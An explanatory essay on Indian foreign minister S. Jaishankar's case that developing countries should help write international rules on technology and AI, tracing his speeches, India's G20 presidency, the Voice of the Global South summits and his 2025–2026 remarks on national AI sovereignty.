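# S. Jaishankar on the Global South's voice in AI and technology governance

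## Who is S. Jaishankar, and why does he say developing countries must help write technology's rules?

S. Jaishankar has been India's external affairs minister, or foreign minister, since 30 May 2019. He argues that developing countries should help write the international rules on technology, and lately on artificial intelligence (AI), instead of following rules written by richer states. A career diplomat, he joined the Indian Foreign Service in 1977 and was ambassador to the Czech Republic, China and the United States. From 2015 to 2018 he was foreign secretary, the most senior civil servant in the ministry he now runs. His official biography, the Ministry of External Affairs' *External Affairs Minister*, also lists a job at Tata Sons, the holding company of the Tata industrial group, and two books on foreign policy. He was the first former foreign secretary to head the ministry, according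 to The Quint's *S Jaishankar*.

As India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar runs the country's diplomacy, including its embassies, its positions at the United Nations and its negotiations with other governments. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology handles domestic AI policy. Jaishankar respected this split when he opened the Global Technology Summit in New Delhi in December 2023. He told the audience that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for electronics and IT, was "absolutely the right person" in government to address responsible AI, ThePrint reported. The programme in Carnegie India's *2023 Global Technology Summit* (2023) lists an official from the same ministry speaking for India on the panel about AI's future. The foreign ministry also has a technology division, whose job, Jaishankar said in *EAM's remarks at the Global Technology Summit*, a transcript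 from December 2020, was to follow technologies with strategic consequences and the international talks about them.

### The terms he uses

"Global South" refers to the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania as a political group. There is no agreed list of members. Jaishankar defines the group by its history. In the *Opening Remarks by External Affairs Minister Dr S Jaishankar* (2023), delivered to an online summit of developing countries that January, he spoke of a shared colonial past and of inequities in the present world order. India decided which countries to invite to that summit. China also claims to belong to the group. Its vice president, Han Zheng, told the UN in September 2023 that China would stay in the family of developing countries, as New Straits Times (2023) reported.

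Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange, on which governments and companies build services. India's version, India Stack, includes Aadhaar, a national digital identity, and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money in real time. Carnegie India's *2022 Global Technology Summit* (2022) credits India Stack with widening access to public and financial services. It also warns that in India's wider digital infrastructure programme, the state may crowd out private initiative, and that the systems need regulation and money for upkeep. Jaishankar speaks at the annual summit, which Carnegie India, a think tank, hosts jointly with his ministry, so his own officials help assemble the audience.

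"Reformed multilateralism" is India's phrase for changing the UN and other international bodies so that developing countries have more say in them. In 2020, Jaishankar compared the UN to a product that was 75 years old and undeniably out of date, and noted that its membership had roughly quadrupled. He wanted broader representation at the top, decided by elections. He cited peacekeeping, where the countries that decide the rules are not the ones that send the troops. He acknowledged that small groups of states were already making deals outside the UN, but considered this a second-best answer.

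### The argument, premise by premise

Jaishankar made his case at several events, mostly between November 2022 and December 2023. His speeches to the UN and to the G20 foreign ministers have official texts. The quotations from the two Global Technology Summits and the B20 business forum come from the Indian news agencies ANI and PTI, whose versions differ slightly.

1. *Technology is not politically neutral (Global Technology Summit, 29 November 2022).* "We have to stop pretending that there is something neutral about technology," he said, in the ANI text that Firstpost's *Global technology summit 2022* (2022) carried. PTI, on NDTV, has "thinking" where ANI has "pretending". His example was data: where India's data sits, who processes it, and what they do with it. He then offered a choice between "collaborative globalization" and a model that lets a few players dominate. A year earlier, at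 a technology forum called the Sydney Dialogue, he had explained the idea more modestly, saying that technology is political because players use it to advance their goals, according to The Arunachal Times. By 2022 he was saying that politics is built into technology. That is a stronger thesis, but the rest of his case needs only the modest one: if control of a technology helps a state or a company get its way, it matters who has control.

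2. *Developing countries have been consumers and not producers, and they depend on a few suppliers (B20, 27 August 2023).* The B20 is the official business forum of the G20 group of large economies. Jaishankar told it that three or four decades of globalisation had concentrated production, for reasons that ran from scale and subsidy to technology and strategic choices. The Global South supplied resources for others to manufacture with, as ThePrint's *G20 mandate cannot be advanced unless issues of Global South addressed* (2023) recorded. It also ended up with debts it could not carry, from what he called "opaque initiatives", in the words that LatestLY (2023) printed. He proposed a "re-globalisation" with several centres of production. Most of this concerns goods. On the digital side, Udayavani's *Global South seeks democratic, diversified re-globalisation* (2023) has him drawing one comparison: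 worries about supply chains have a counterpart there in anxieties about trust and transparency. The premise fits computer chips well. How far it fits software or AI models is less clear, because a country can import a model and still build its own products on it. At the same forum it was Prime Minister Narendra Modi who brought up AI, with a call for business and governments to promote ethical AI, according to narendramodi.in's *PM Modi attends B20 Summit India 2023* (2023).

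3. *The Covid pandemic showed what that dependence costs (B20, August 2023; UN General Assembly, 26 September 2023).* At the B20 he said the danger of relying on a few suppliers had become "starkly apparent" in health, and that it applied to nearly everything else. A month later, in the *National Statement by External Affairs Minister, Dr. S. Jaishankar* (2023), he told the General Assembly that the world must never repeat the injustice of "vaccine apartheid". He was still using the example in May 2026, when he told an audience in Suriname that one wealthy nation had stockpiled enough vaccine for eight times its population, as Business Today's *India Rose To The Occasion* (2026) reported. Two things went wrong in that episode. Poorer countries lacked factories, and richer countries decided where the doses went. New factories would ease the shortage without a change to any global rule, so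 the case for a share in rule-making has to rest on the hoarding.

4. *Institutions designed in 1945 do not carry developing countries' concerns (G20 foreign ministers' meeting, 2 March 2023).* In his *Opening remarks by External Affairs Minister at the G20 Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2023) he said that the global architecture was in its eighth decade and reflected neither today's politics nor its economics, demographics or aspirations. Leaders had talked of reform since 2005 without result. "Global decision making must be democratized if it has to have a future," he concluded. He blamed the states that benefit. In remarks that September he singled out the UN Security Council as the place where those with influence most resist change, and added that some of the resisters may not think of themselves as the North, Telangana Today reported.

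5. *So states should democratise and regulate technology, and keep a few players from monopolising it (Global Technology Summit, 4 December 2023).* According to ThePrint, he presented DPI as what Modi calls "democratising technology", with the volume of UPI payments as proof that people take up technology once someone offers it. He said that many technologies have downsides, which the world has handled in the past through regimes, treaties and rules. He added that a globalised economy means "dispersed production". The warning about monopoly rests on a paraphrase in Prensa Latina's *India stresses the need to democratize technology* (2023), and ANI's longer account of the speech does not include the word. It does match what he had said at the Sydney Dialogue in 2021, when he rejected "data pillaging" as a basis for global business and said that "the 19th-century principle of capitalism" could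 not govern the world of data.

The premise about 1945 connects least well to technology. At the December 2023 summit, Abhishek Singh of the electronics and IT ministry listed the AI texts he wanted to bring together, as quoted by ThePrint (2023): the G7's Hiroshima process, the G20 declaration, US guidelines and the British summit at Bletchley Park. None of the four came out of the UN, so the age of the UN's design explains little about who was writing norms for AI at the time. The list better fits Jaishankar's complaint to the General Assembly that, for all the talk of a rules-based order, a handful of countries still set the agenda and try to "define the norms".

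Jaishankar also uses "democratise" in different senses in different speeches. In the UPI example, it means that ordinary Indians can use a payment system. When he spoke to the G20 foreign ministers, it meant that more governments should take part in decisions. Millions of people may pay by phone under standards that their government had no part in setting, so India's success with DPI is evidence only about access.

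### From being affected to writing the rules

At the B20, Jaishankar argued that countries affected by a decision deserve a hearing. That principle is commonly accepted, but it is a smaller claim than saying they should help write the rules. He said most of the Global South would not be at the G20 table, although these countries faced the problems on its agenda, and it seemed to him extremely unfair to discuss their concerns without listening to them. India therefore convened a summit, collected their priorities and took them to the G20 "on their behalf". Governments that India represents in this way have no vote on the text and cannot reject a bad compromise. The African Union's permanent membership of the G20, which Jaishankar credited to India's initiative, comes much closer to the role in writing rules that he asks for.

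Jaishankar's UN speech gives a further, good reason why developing countries should help write the rules rather than only be heard. He said a fair order means ensuring that "rule makers do not subjugate rule takers". Those who write rules alone can listen to an objection and then ignore it, so consultation does not protect anyone who lacks a share in the decision. He added that rules work only when they apply equally to all, which is a separate demand and a weaker safeguard. A rule that made every AI developer pay for an expensive audit would apply equally in California and Kenya but would shut out far more firms in Kenya.

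He also makes a practical argument, telling the General Assembly that effectiveness and credibility both depend on broad representation. Peacekeeping shows how this could work, because governments that supply troops know what the rules are like on the ground and can stop sending troops. A country that buys its AI from abroad has less to withhold, though it may still have data, skilled people or a large market. Jaishankar has pointed to this kind of interdependence. The Morung Express' *New 'forms of dominations' interfering in the Global South* reported his remark that no country, however powerful, can generate or control all the talent, data and resources it needs. India can bargain with all of these, but a small island state has very little to bargain with and must rely almost entirely on the argument from fairness.

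Jaishankar's own remarks complicate this argument. In the November 2022 speech, he declared the Westphalian model of international relations over, by which he meant the view of states as equal, sealed units. He said that what happens inside the "black box" does matter. He was talking about India's choice of technology partners, but if the same reasoning were applied to rule-making, a government's claim to a seat would depend partly on how it treats its own people and their data, not only on whether it is affected.

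Capacity is also a difficulty. In *AI for All, Beyond the Global North*, a Carnegie India commentary published a week before the December summit, Sharma and Ramann (2023) judged India's foundations in AI infrastructure relatively limited compared with those of jurisdictions that had begun to set norms. At the summit, Jaishankar similarly described India as playing "catch up in many areas". Most of the countries India speaks for are further behind, and a delegation without its own specialists may end up signing what others drafted. His answer is capacity building, meaning the training, institutions and technical help that let a country run and regulate a technology itself. He told the B20 that India had trained 200,000 people from more than 60 countries, though that total covers far more than technology.

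### Fairness and India's interest

Jaishankar's objections to vaccine hoarding, and to a UN leadership in which more than fifty African states lack a voice, are claims about fairness that would stand even if India gained nothing from them. His claim that technology is political serves India more directly. ThePrint (2022) reported that in the same 2022 speech he defended India's 2020 ban on certain apps as a matter of national security, without naming China, and predicted more talk of "trusted geographies" for data. South Asia Times' *Technology is not agnostic* (2022) says he chooses partners by who gives India access, who provides markets and who collaborates. "The rise of India is deeply linked to the rise of Indian technology," he said, and he named semiconductors, 5G, AI and commercial space launches. These are the aims of a rising power, and a world of trusted geographies could easily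 exclude some developing countries.

His case for spreading production draws on both motives. It would bring work and skills to countries that now mostly import, and India, with its large industrial base, would be among the first to gain. At a later Global South summit, he said that what India once argued as socio-economic justice had become an equally compelling argument about predictability for the whole world, according to remarks published by the Consulate General of India, Hong Kong. His case for DPI also draws on both motives. He told the 2022 summit that India wanted to take to the Global South what it had "performed and delivered at home", and in ThePrint's *India walked the talk when it comes to Global South* he called India's innovations "replicable models". Governments that adopt them may get cheap and useful public systems, while India gets influence over the standards and a market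 for its companies.

"Obviously India has an interest in the matter," Jaishankar said of UN reform in 2020. He told the General Assembly in 2023 that India had never seen its national interest as contradicting the global good, and that it sought to be a leading power in order to take on more responsibility. He may be sincere, but India's interest and the global good can differ, and the Security Council is a clear example. International Business Times' *Countries With Influence Are Resisting Change In A World Of 'Double Standards'* described India as actively pushing for a seat at the global decision-making table, partly through council reform. A permanent seat for India would make the council more representative of the world's population, but it would give Sierra Leone and Suriname no more votes there than they have now.

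## What did the Voice of the Global South Summits and the G20 presidency say about technology and AI?

India hosted three online Voice of the Global South Summits, in January 2023, November 2023 and August 2024. Jaishankar opened two sessions at each, and he does not mention AI in any of the six published texts. He spoke about data skills, India's digital systems and access to technology. Prime Minister Modi raised AI at the November 2023 summit, and G20 leaders included a non-binding paragraph on it in the New Delhi Leaders' Declaration of September 2023.

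### The January 2023 consultation

India held the G20 presidency for a year from December 2022. It planned to ask developing countries outside the G20 what they wanted, argue for it in the group's meetings, and then report back to them. In *PM's remarks at opening session of Voice of Global South Summit 2023*, Modi (2023) said ideas from the January 2023 summit "can form the basis of our Voice in the G-20".

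The Ministry of External Affairs' *1st Voice of Global South Summit 2023* lists 125 attending countries: 47 from Africa, 31 from Asia, 29 from Latin America and the Caribbean, 11 from Oceania and 7 from Europe. Modi chaired the opening and closing leaders' sessions. Other Indian ministers chaired sessions for their counterparts in fields such as finance, energy and health, but there was no session for technology ministers. Jaishankar chaired one session on the Global South's priorities and another on suggestions for India's G20 presidency.

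In the priorities session on 12 January, Jaishankar (2023), in *Remarks by External Affairs Minister, Dr. S. Jaishankar*, said developing countries should stop "being on the receiving end of technological patronage" and use innovations led by the Global South. ThePrint's *Case for Global South-sensitive model of globalisation becoming stronger*, a PTI report from the same day, includes the phrase. He did not define patronage, but the word suggests a donor who decides what to give and on what terms. He then offered India's systems for identification, payments, welfare transfers, digital health, commerce and logistics, and promised that they would be affordable. He said India also looked forward to "simple, scalable and sustainable solutions" from elsewhere in the Global South.

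A country that adopts an Indian payment system is still using someone else's technology. It escapes patronage only if it can alter the system, run it with its own staff and switch to another. Jaishankar did not discuss those conditions.

The next day Jaishankar asked for international cooperation on "data-related capacities, innovations, and technologies". He said that countries differed in how ready they were to engage with data-driven innovation, and that India wanted to narrow the digital divide between them. He did not connect this to AI, which a country also needs data and people who can work with it to build. He mentioned "emerging technologies" only once, to say that they had increased the threat of terrorism.

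Jaishankar made the data proposal before the other ministers had spoken. His opening remarks listed data for development among India's goals as G20 president, alongside a Green Development Pact and reform of multilateral institutions. India may have consulted other governments beforehand, but data for development still looks more like an Indian priority that the guests could support than a request they brought to the meeting.

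### What ministers agreed in Varanasi and Bengaluru

Jaishankar followed up the data proposal himself when he chaired the G20 development ministers' meeting in Varanasi on 12 June 2023. He chaired it because India has no development minister and his ministry runs its aid. The G20's *Varanasi Development Ministerial* (2023) records that Russia refused to treat the outcome document as a common text because two of its paragraphs dealt with the war in Ukraine, and that China objected to any reference to the war. The ministers still unanimously adopted an action plan for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030.

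*G20 2023 Action Plan on Accelerating Progress on the SDGs* (G20, 2023) contains seven principles on data for development, several of which deal with AI. The ministers wanted better data on women, young people and vulnerable groups, because gaps in a data set can produce biased AI applications. They also supported ways for people to report discrimination and have automated decisions corrected, with human oversight. The plan, which came from a meeting that Jaishankar chaired, contains more practical detail on AI than the G20 leaders provided three months later.

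The ministers also came close to Jaishankar's argument about rule-making when they agreed to promote support that would help developing countries take a larger part "in international dialogues on data-related issues". Taking part in a dialogue is much less than having a vote, and the support is voluntary. Technology assistance is also to come "on voluntary and mutually agreed terms", so a government that has the technology may decline to share it. The firmest offer came from India, which said it would launch a Data for Development Capacity Building Initiative to train policymakers and officials from developing countries.

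A different ministry from Jaishankar's handled digital public infrastructure (DPI). Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister of electronics and IT, chaired the meeting of G20 digital economy ministers in Bengaluru on 19 August. According to the G20's *Outcome Document and Chair's Statement* (2023), the ministers welcomed a framework for DPI with three components: technology (software and standards that work together), governance and community. The G20 took up India's term, but the ministers called DPI "an evolving concept" and left each country free to choose its own technology or use a different name.

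The ministers also warned that without safeguards, steady funding and technical help, a country may end up with poorly built systems that leak personal data or give officials and companies improper access to it. This matters for Jaishankar's January offer because the countries with the most to gain from ready-made systems are often the least able to pay for their upkeep and supervision. The main text of the ministers' Bengaluru agreement mentions AI only once, among the topics that Brazil planned to take up as the next G20 president.

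### The G20 New Delhi Leaders' Declaration

Amitabh Kant led the negotiation of the leaders' text as India's sherpa, the official who represents a head of government in the talks before a summit. The working groups on development and on the digital economy both reported to the sherpas. Since the Bengaluru ministers had written so little about AI, the sherpas probably worked out the leaders' paragraph on it in their own talks. Jaishankar's clearest personal responsibility was for the data principles.

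In the AI paragraph, the leaders of the G20 (2023) promised to work together to "equitably share its benefits and mitigate risks". They also promised to promote "further discussions on international governance for AI". They listed the issues that responsible AI raises, among them human rights, transparency, safety, human oversight, bias and privacy. These "must be addressed", they wrote, without assigning the job to anyone. Three undertakings follow:

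- The leaders reaffirmed the G20's AI principles of 2019 and said they would "endeavour to share information" on using AI in the digital economy.
- They would take a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation that maximises benefits and takes account of risks.
- They would promote responsible AI for reaching the Sustainable Development Goals.

A G20 declaration is a political statement, and the G20 has no permanent secretariat to enforce it. The leaders set no deadline for the discussions on AI governance and did not say where they should take place. A government could regulate AI strictly or hardly at all and still claim to be following a pro-innovation approach that considers risk. The 2019 AI principles are no more binding. The G20 took them from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that India does not belong to, so the one AI standard the leaders cited came from a process in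 which few developing countries took part.

For Jaishankar's case, the most telling feature of the declaration's paragraph on AI is that it does not mention developing countries. The part on finance does call for more "representation and voice of developing countries" in international economic and financial institutions. A general commitment near the start to strengthen those countries' voice in global decision-making could be read as covering AI. On AI specifically, the leaders offered developing countries a share of the benefits but no role in writing the rules.

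The declaration contains more on data and DPI, where the choice of verb matters. In diplomatic drafting, "endorse" means approving a text's content, "welcome" is a little weaker, and "take note of" only acknowledges that the text exists.

| Text or proposal | Where it came from | What the leaders did |
|---|---|---|
| Principles on data for development | Development ministers, Varanasi | Endorsed them |
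| Data for Development Capacity Building Initiative | India | Welcomed the decision to launch it |
| Framework for DPI | Digital economy ministers, Bengaluru | Welcomed it as "voluntary and suggested" |
| Global DPI Repository, an online library of countries' systems and experience | India | Welcomed India's plan to build and maintain it |
| One Future Alliance, to fund and assist DPI in low- and middle-income countries | India | Took note of the proposal |

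The leaders showed the least enthusiasm for the One Future Alliance, the proposal most likely to cost them money, and the most for the data principles, which ask for voluntary help and leave each country's laws unchanged. Governments that could not agree on a paragraph about Ukraine in June or August may have agreed so easily on technology because none of them would have to do what they agreed to.

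### What India reported back in November 2023

The second summit took place on 17 November 2023, ten weeks after the G20 published its declaration. Modi said in *Prime Minister Narendra Modi's opening remarks at session 2* that around 130 countries took part. In *Opening Remarks by EAM, Dr. S. Jaishankar at the Foreign Ministers' Session*, Jaishankar (2023) told his counterparts that India was there "to report back to all of you".

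Jaishankar went through the declaration's main features, from the action plan on the development goals to principles on hydrogen and food security. On technology, he highlighted its emphasis on digital public infrastructure. He did not mention the AI paragraph or the principles on data for development, although he had asked for that work in January and chaired the meeting that adopted the principles. He listed the One Future Alliance with the International Solar Alliance and the Coalition for Disaster Resilient Infrastructure as institutions that offer solutions from the Global South, but the G20 had only taken note of a proposal for it.

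Modi told the same summit that new technology should not widen the gap between North and South, and that in the era of AI there was "a great need to use technology in a responsible manner" (PMIndia, *PM's Opening Remarks during the 2nd Voice of Global South Summit*). He pointed to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence summit, which India would host the following month. Business Standard (2023) dated it to 12–14 December and described it as covering responsible AI, data governance, the future of work and commercialisation. The partnership's members were then mostly richer countries, and most of the governments listening to Modi did not belong to it.

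Piyush Goyal, the commerce minister, also spoke of "an era of AI" in the trade ministers' session that day. He said India was using technology to make global trade fairer, for instance by digitising trade documents (Goyal, 2023).

Jaishankar left AI out, although he had named it among the technologies behind India's rise a year earlier and governments had met at Bletchley Park to discuss AI safety only two weeks before. His deference to the electronics ministry explains part of the omission, but not all of it, because AI is not Goyal's portfolio either. The most likely explanation is that he was talking about what India could offer. In 2023 India had identity and payment systems that worked for hundreds of millions of people, but nothing comparable in AI.

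He gave much more weight to the African Union. He called its admission as a permanent member of the G20 "perhaps, the most satisfying outcome" of the presidency and said it had given a voice to Africa's 1.4 billion people. At the foreign ministers' other session that day, Jaishankar (2023) said in his second set of *Opening Remarks* that the admission had shown "that global groupings are amenable to change", and that the same spirit should now guide reform of the United Nations. Modi attributed the admission to India's efforts, whereas the G20 leaders had commended all members for preparing the way.

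The African Union's seat in the G20 is a limited model for the UN. The G20 has no charter, so its members can admit a new member whenever they all agree. A new permanent seat on the Security Council would require an amendment to the UN Charter, which any of the five permanent members can block.

The precedent fits AI better because, like the G20, the G7 and the summits that began at Bletchley Park have no charter. Their members or hosts could admit developing countries as easily as the G20 admitted the African Union. Jaishankar did not make this point, though it would have helped his argument. The African Union took its seat at the New Delhi summit, too late to negotiate the AI paragraph as a member. It could only begin to influence G20 technology policy under the presidencies that followed, Brazil's in 2024 and South Africa's in 2025.

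### The August 2024 summit, and the absence of a fourth

The third summit, on 17 August 2024, drew 123 countries. Its guests included 21 heads of state or government and 34 foreign ministers, according to the Ministry of External Affairs' *Chair's Summary* (2024). Technology had a more prominent place than in January 2023. In *Opening Remarks by EAM, Dr. S. Jaishankar at the Foreign Ministers' Session*, Jaishankar (2024) set four themes for discussion, including "Democratising Digital Transformations". Under that heading, he said briefly that India's experience with DPI would interest its partners and that they could gain from digital exchanges with one another. He also wanted "critical technologies" to flow to the Global South, but he was talking about climate and energy.

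In his *Opening Remarks* to the session on global governance, Jaishankar (2024) called access to finance and technology "the keys to unlock the development potential of the Global South". He asked for a "more proactive and willing culture" in sharing them and gave India Stack as an example. He treated UN reform separately. He makes the same division in all six speeches, asking for a greater say in institutions and for access, skills and exchange in technology. His wider argument joins the two, but he did not present it to the governments on whose behalf he makes it.

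He did not mention AI or the Global Digital Compact, although in the other session he had urged the ministers to make their interests heard at the UN's Summit of the Future the following month. Governments adopted the compact, which includes commitments on AI governance, at that summit.

He added that if the world would not respond, the Global South "must devise its own initiatives". His examples were the International Solar Alliance, the disaster coalition, a biofuel alliance, a campaign for greener lifestyles and an alliance to protect big cats. None is about digital technology, and the list no longer included the One Future Alliance, which he had praised nine months before.

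Modi's opening speech did not name AI this time. In PMIndia's *PM's opening remarks at the Inaugural Leaders' Session*, he warned of a "technology divide" and announced money and agreements for sharing India's digital systems. He also described the Global DPI Repository as the first multilateral consensus on DPI, which goes further than the sentence in which the G20 leaders welcomed an Indian plan. Later he proposed a Global Development Compact, with technology sharing as one of its four parts.

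AI came up in a session for IT ministers, where S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in the electronics ministry, led for India. According to the ministry's summary, participants discussed how DPI and "responsible and accessible" AI tools could together improve public services, production and growth. The summary records no discussion of who should set the rules for AI. It also attributes views to "ministers" and "participants" without naming their countries, so readers cannot tell whether any government asked for more than the use of AI.

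India does not appear to have held a fourth summit. A Ministry of External Affairs page updated in May 2026 listed only three. Jaishankar has since used a smaller format, a gathering of "like-minded" countries at the UN in New York. Chairing it on 22 September 2026, he said that the Global South was in the front row of the global crisis but "in the back row of decision-making", as Prokerala's *EAM Jaishankar calls for strengthening Global South solidarity to face crises* (2026) reported. He asked for the Global South to have a place in the structures that decide on issues directly affecting its future.

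## What does he want for AI itself?

Jaishankar wants each country to be free to build and use AI in its own way, and developing countries to take part in decisions about it. In September 2025 he suggested AI to other developing countries as a topic for discussion. In September 2026 he went further, telling the UN General Assembly that every nation has a right to shape its own AI. He usually gives the subject a few sentences in a speech about something else, and he has not yet tied it to a treaty, an institution or a specific rule.

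### From a topic for discussion to a national right

On 23 September 2025 India hosted a meeting of like-minded Global South countries in New York. In his *Remarks by EAM Dr. S. Jaishankar at High Level Meeting* (2025), Jaishankar made five proposals. Four were to consult more, share what each country does well, start climate initiatives that "serve the Global South rather than justify the Global North", and reform the UN. His proposal on AI was the weakest, asking the other governments only to "discuss the promise" of technologies on the horizon. He kept it separate from the proposal on reform.

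Four days later, he devoted three sentences to AI in his *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Dr. S. Jaishankar at the General Debate* (2025). He said it had "a particular promise for development" and that inclusion and impact would be the watchwords of India's coming summit. Elsewhere in the speech, he listed "heightened technology control" among the world's economic worries, alongside the grip on supply chains and critical minerals. He named no country, but the phrase fits export restrictions such as those the United States places on advanced chips. He also said that one of three ideas guiding India's foreign policy is self-reliance, meaning that the country develops its own capabilities and talent.

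He made his fullest statement on AI on 7 October 2025 at the Trust and Safety India Festival, a preparatory event for the AI Impact Summit. He said that for a society like India, responsible AI means home-grown tools and frameworks, "self-assessment protocols for innovators" and guidelines. The quotation is from the official text, *EAM’s remarks at Trust & Safety India Festival 2025* (Embassy of India, Kathmandu, 2025).

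This is the closest he has come to describing how a country should regulate AI, and the rules would be light. Developers would check their own products, and he did not mention licences, outside auditors or penalties. A start-up can afford such a system, and a government with few specialists can run it, but a company has a strong incentive to pass its own test. Jaishankar told the same audience that people with "skin in the game" influence some of the talk about AI's benefits and risks, but he did not apply the point to self-assessment.

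He added that India "bears a special responsibility" because many other countries, especially in the Global South, look to it for inspiration. As evidence, he cited foreign interest in India's digital public infrastructure, which he said often comes up when he travels. He could see that interest extending to AI. This was a forecast, and a government that admires India's payment system may still get its AI, and its ideas about AI, from elsewhere.

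On 19 February 2026, the day Modi inaugurated the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Jaishankar was addressing a conference of French ambassadors in Paris, according to the daily highlights of the Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The ministry's list of his speeches has no entry for the summit. A week later, at the Asia Economic Dialogue, a conference on trade and geopolitics, he said the summit had underscored how India could build on its digital capabilities and talent to bring AI into wide use, as PTI reported in Daily Excelsior's *Current decade turbulent but India managed challenges through nimble, grounded policies*.

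The like-minded countries met again in New York on 22 September 2026. By then other leaders were pressing for common safety standards for frontier AI, the most capable models, and for ways to verify that developers meet them. Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026) reported that Finland and Norway were leading one initiative for closer cooperation. Jaishankar wanted the Global South to use its existing forums to keep its concerns from being pushed aside. According to the news agency IANS, he said that AI must remain "human-centric" and that members should share the tools and frameworks they develop at home.

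The offer to share tools is more useful than the previous year's request for a discussion, though the tools would need adapting. A bias test written in India would probably look for caste, and a Kenyan regulator would have to rebuild it around ethnicity and local languages. He also repeated the previous year's call for reform. His complaint that the Global South sits in the back row was about decision-making in general, and The New Indian Express' *‘Global South in front row of global crisis, back row of decision-making’* (2026) reports that he called reform of the UN and other multilateral bodies essential. He said that international organisations ought to deliver solutions but had become "a problem for us to solve".

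He went furthest at the General Assembly on 26 September. "We believe in the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem," he said, as quoted in Prokerala's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026). He said this covered a nation's own models and deployment strategies, in line with its goals and priorities. AI would also be "very much part of our partnership agenda" with the Global South, as ANI quoted him in Webindia123's *EAM Jaishankar highlights AI role in human empowerment at UNGA* (2026). He had described self-reliance as India's own guiding idea in 2025, and now claimed its equivalent in AI for every nation.

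Late in the year he spoke more about India's own strength. At a newspaper conference in November he called economic programmes such as Atmanirbhar Bharat ("self-reliant India") "the building blocks of a foreign policy", according to Hindustan Times' *Chips, AI, and factories* (2026). On 3 December he told the Global Technology Summit in New Delhi that technology was spreading too quickly and unevenly for any country to shape the international order as tightly as before. He called the result an "unstable equilibrium", Open Magazine's *AI, innovation and geopolitics* (2026) reported. He advised governments to identify the technologies that build national power.

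### The risks he names

In October 2025 Jaishankar called concerns about "bias, ethics, privacy and vulnerability" well-founded. He spent more time on the danger that people will lose trust in the institutions they rely on every day. He said people already question the umpire when a result goes against them, so trust needs strengthening in the era of AI. He did not explain how AI would weaken trust, but the most obvious way is through faked recordings of officials or candidates.

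A year later, he told the General Assembly that misuse of AI "is sharpening bias, and diluting mutual respect". Gaps in the data can also bias a model that nobody has misused, as the G20 development ministers recognised at the meeting he chaired in 2023.

He was most specific about security at sea. During the same week in New York, he and the Greek foreign minister, George Gerapetritis, co-chaired a session on AI and international peace that emphasized shipping. IANS's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026) carried his account of it, posted on X. He wrote that AI can help with search and rescue and with spotting suspicious vessels, but can also help attackers scout targets, map weaknesses and mount cyber operations against ships, communication networks and undersea infrastructure. He also wrote that greater autonomy in maritime systems raises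 questions of "attribution, accountability & escalation" and leaves commanders less time to decide. If an uncrewed vessel rams a tanker, for example, the victim's navy may have only minutes to work out who sent it and whether the collision was deliberate.

Jaishankar has also raised two further risks about who has the technology. On 22 September he warned that AI must not create new divides (*AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South*, Hindustan Times, 2026). In December he worried that technology might fall into the wrong hands, and gave the example of AI use by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen (Kumar, 2026, in the Hindi newspaper Dainik Jagran).

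In these published texts and press accounts, Jaishankar does not address loss of control over advanced AI, the possibility that highly capable systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop them. A few of his phrases come close. "Human-centric" could cover it, but he uses the word alongside inclusion and development. In October 2025 he quoted Modi's line that technology is a force for good "only if humanity guides it". He has also spoken about machines that act without an operator at sea, but the danger he saw was a clash between states.

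Other ministers at the same General Assembly came closer to the subject. Singapore's Vivian Balakrishnan called for safeguards to keep people in control of the technology, according to Prokerala's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). Jaishankar may have been silent because he thinks the risk is remote, considers it a matter for the electronics ministry, or had other priorities in speeches with little room for AI.

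### Which New Delhi Declaration?

In his post about the maritime session, Jaishankar wrote that "the New Delhi Declaration" emphasises democratic access to AI resources, secure and trustworthy systems, investment in human capabilities, and AI for "economic growth & social good". He almost certainly meant the AI Impact Summit declaration, though IANS took it to be the text that the BRICS group of emerging economies had adopted in New Delhi earlier that month.

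The post's four points closely follow the themes of the AI summit, and it does not mention BRICS. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises Indias Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, describes the summit's declaration as a consensus on "democratizing AI for economic and social development" and mentions a "Trusted AI Commons" among its provisions. These match what the post says about access, trust, growth and social good. The remaining point is human capabilities, and the Permanent Mission of India to the UN called human capital development "a core focus area" of the summit. Jaishankar also cited the AI Impact Summit in his General Assembly speech that day.

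The agency's reading is understandable because the BRICS meeting was recent and its leaders may have repeated some of the same language. The name has also been used for more than one text. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, used it for the February text, and Jaishankar had spoken in October 2025 of "New Delhi Declarations" in connection with the Global Partnership on AI. The difference matters because the European Union endorsed the AI Impact Summit declaration, as DGA Group noted. Jaishankar was therefore pointing to a text with support among rich countries, which is a better basis for common rules than one agreed by BRICS alone.

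### National freedom and common rules

Giving each nation the right to shape its own AI seems to leave little room for shared rules. If a government can decide which models to build and how to deploy them, it is hard to see what those rules could forbid.

The two are compatible if governments write the common rules jointly and each decides for itself on matters those rules don't cover. Civil aviation works roughly this way. Each state licenses its own airlines, but all of them follow safety standards that governments negotiated, because aircraft cross borders. Jaishankar's remarks support this reading. In the speech that announced the national right, he also called for broad consultation and transparent decisions, and said that "large sections of humanity cannot be excluded from that process". At the maritime session, he treated the UN Charter and the law of the sea as governing what states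 do with AI. In October 2025, he said that India had "consistently advocated for global AI governance" and warned against the temptation to put "narrow self-interest above collective good".

The Indian government's position has the same two sides. *India's Priorities Paper for 81st UNGA*, written by the Permanent Mission of India to the UN before the September 2026 session, sets out an approach called MANAV, an acronym that spells the Hindi word for "human". Its five parts include "Accountable Governance" and "National Sovereignty". The paper also commits India to arguing for the "primacy of Member States" in any AI framework. That would put governments ahead of companies and experts, but it would still allow strict rules as long as governments write them. Jaishankar's line on national rights therefore followed a policy already in place.

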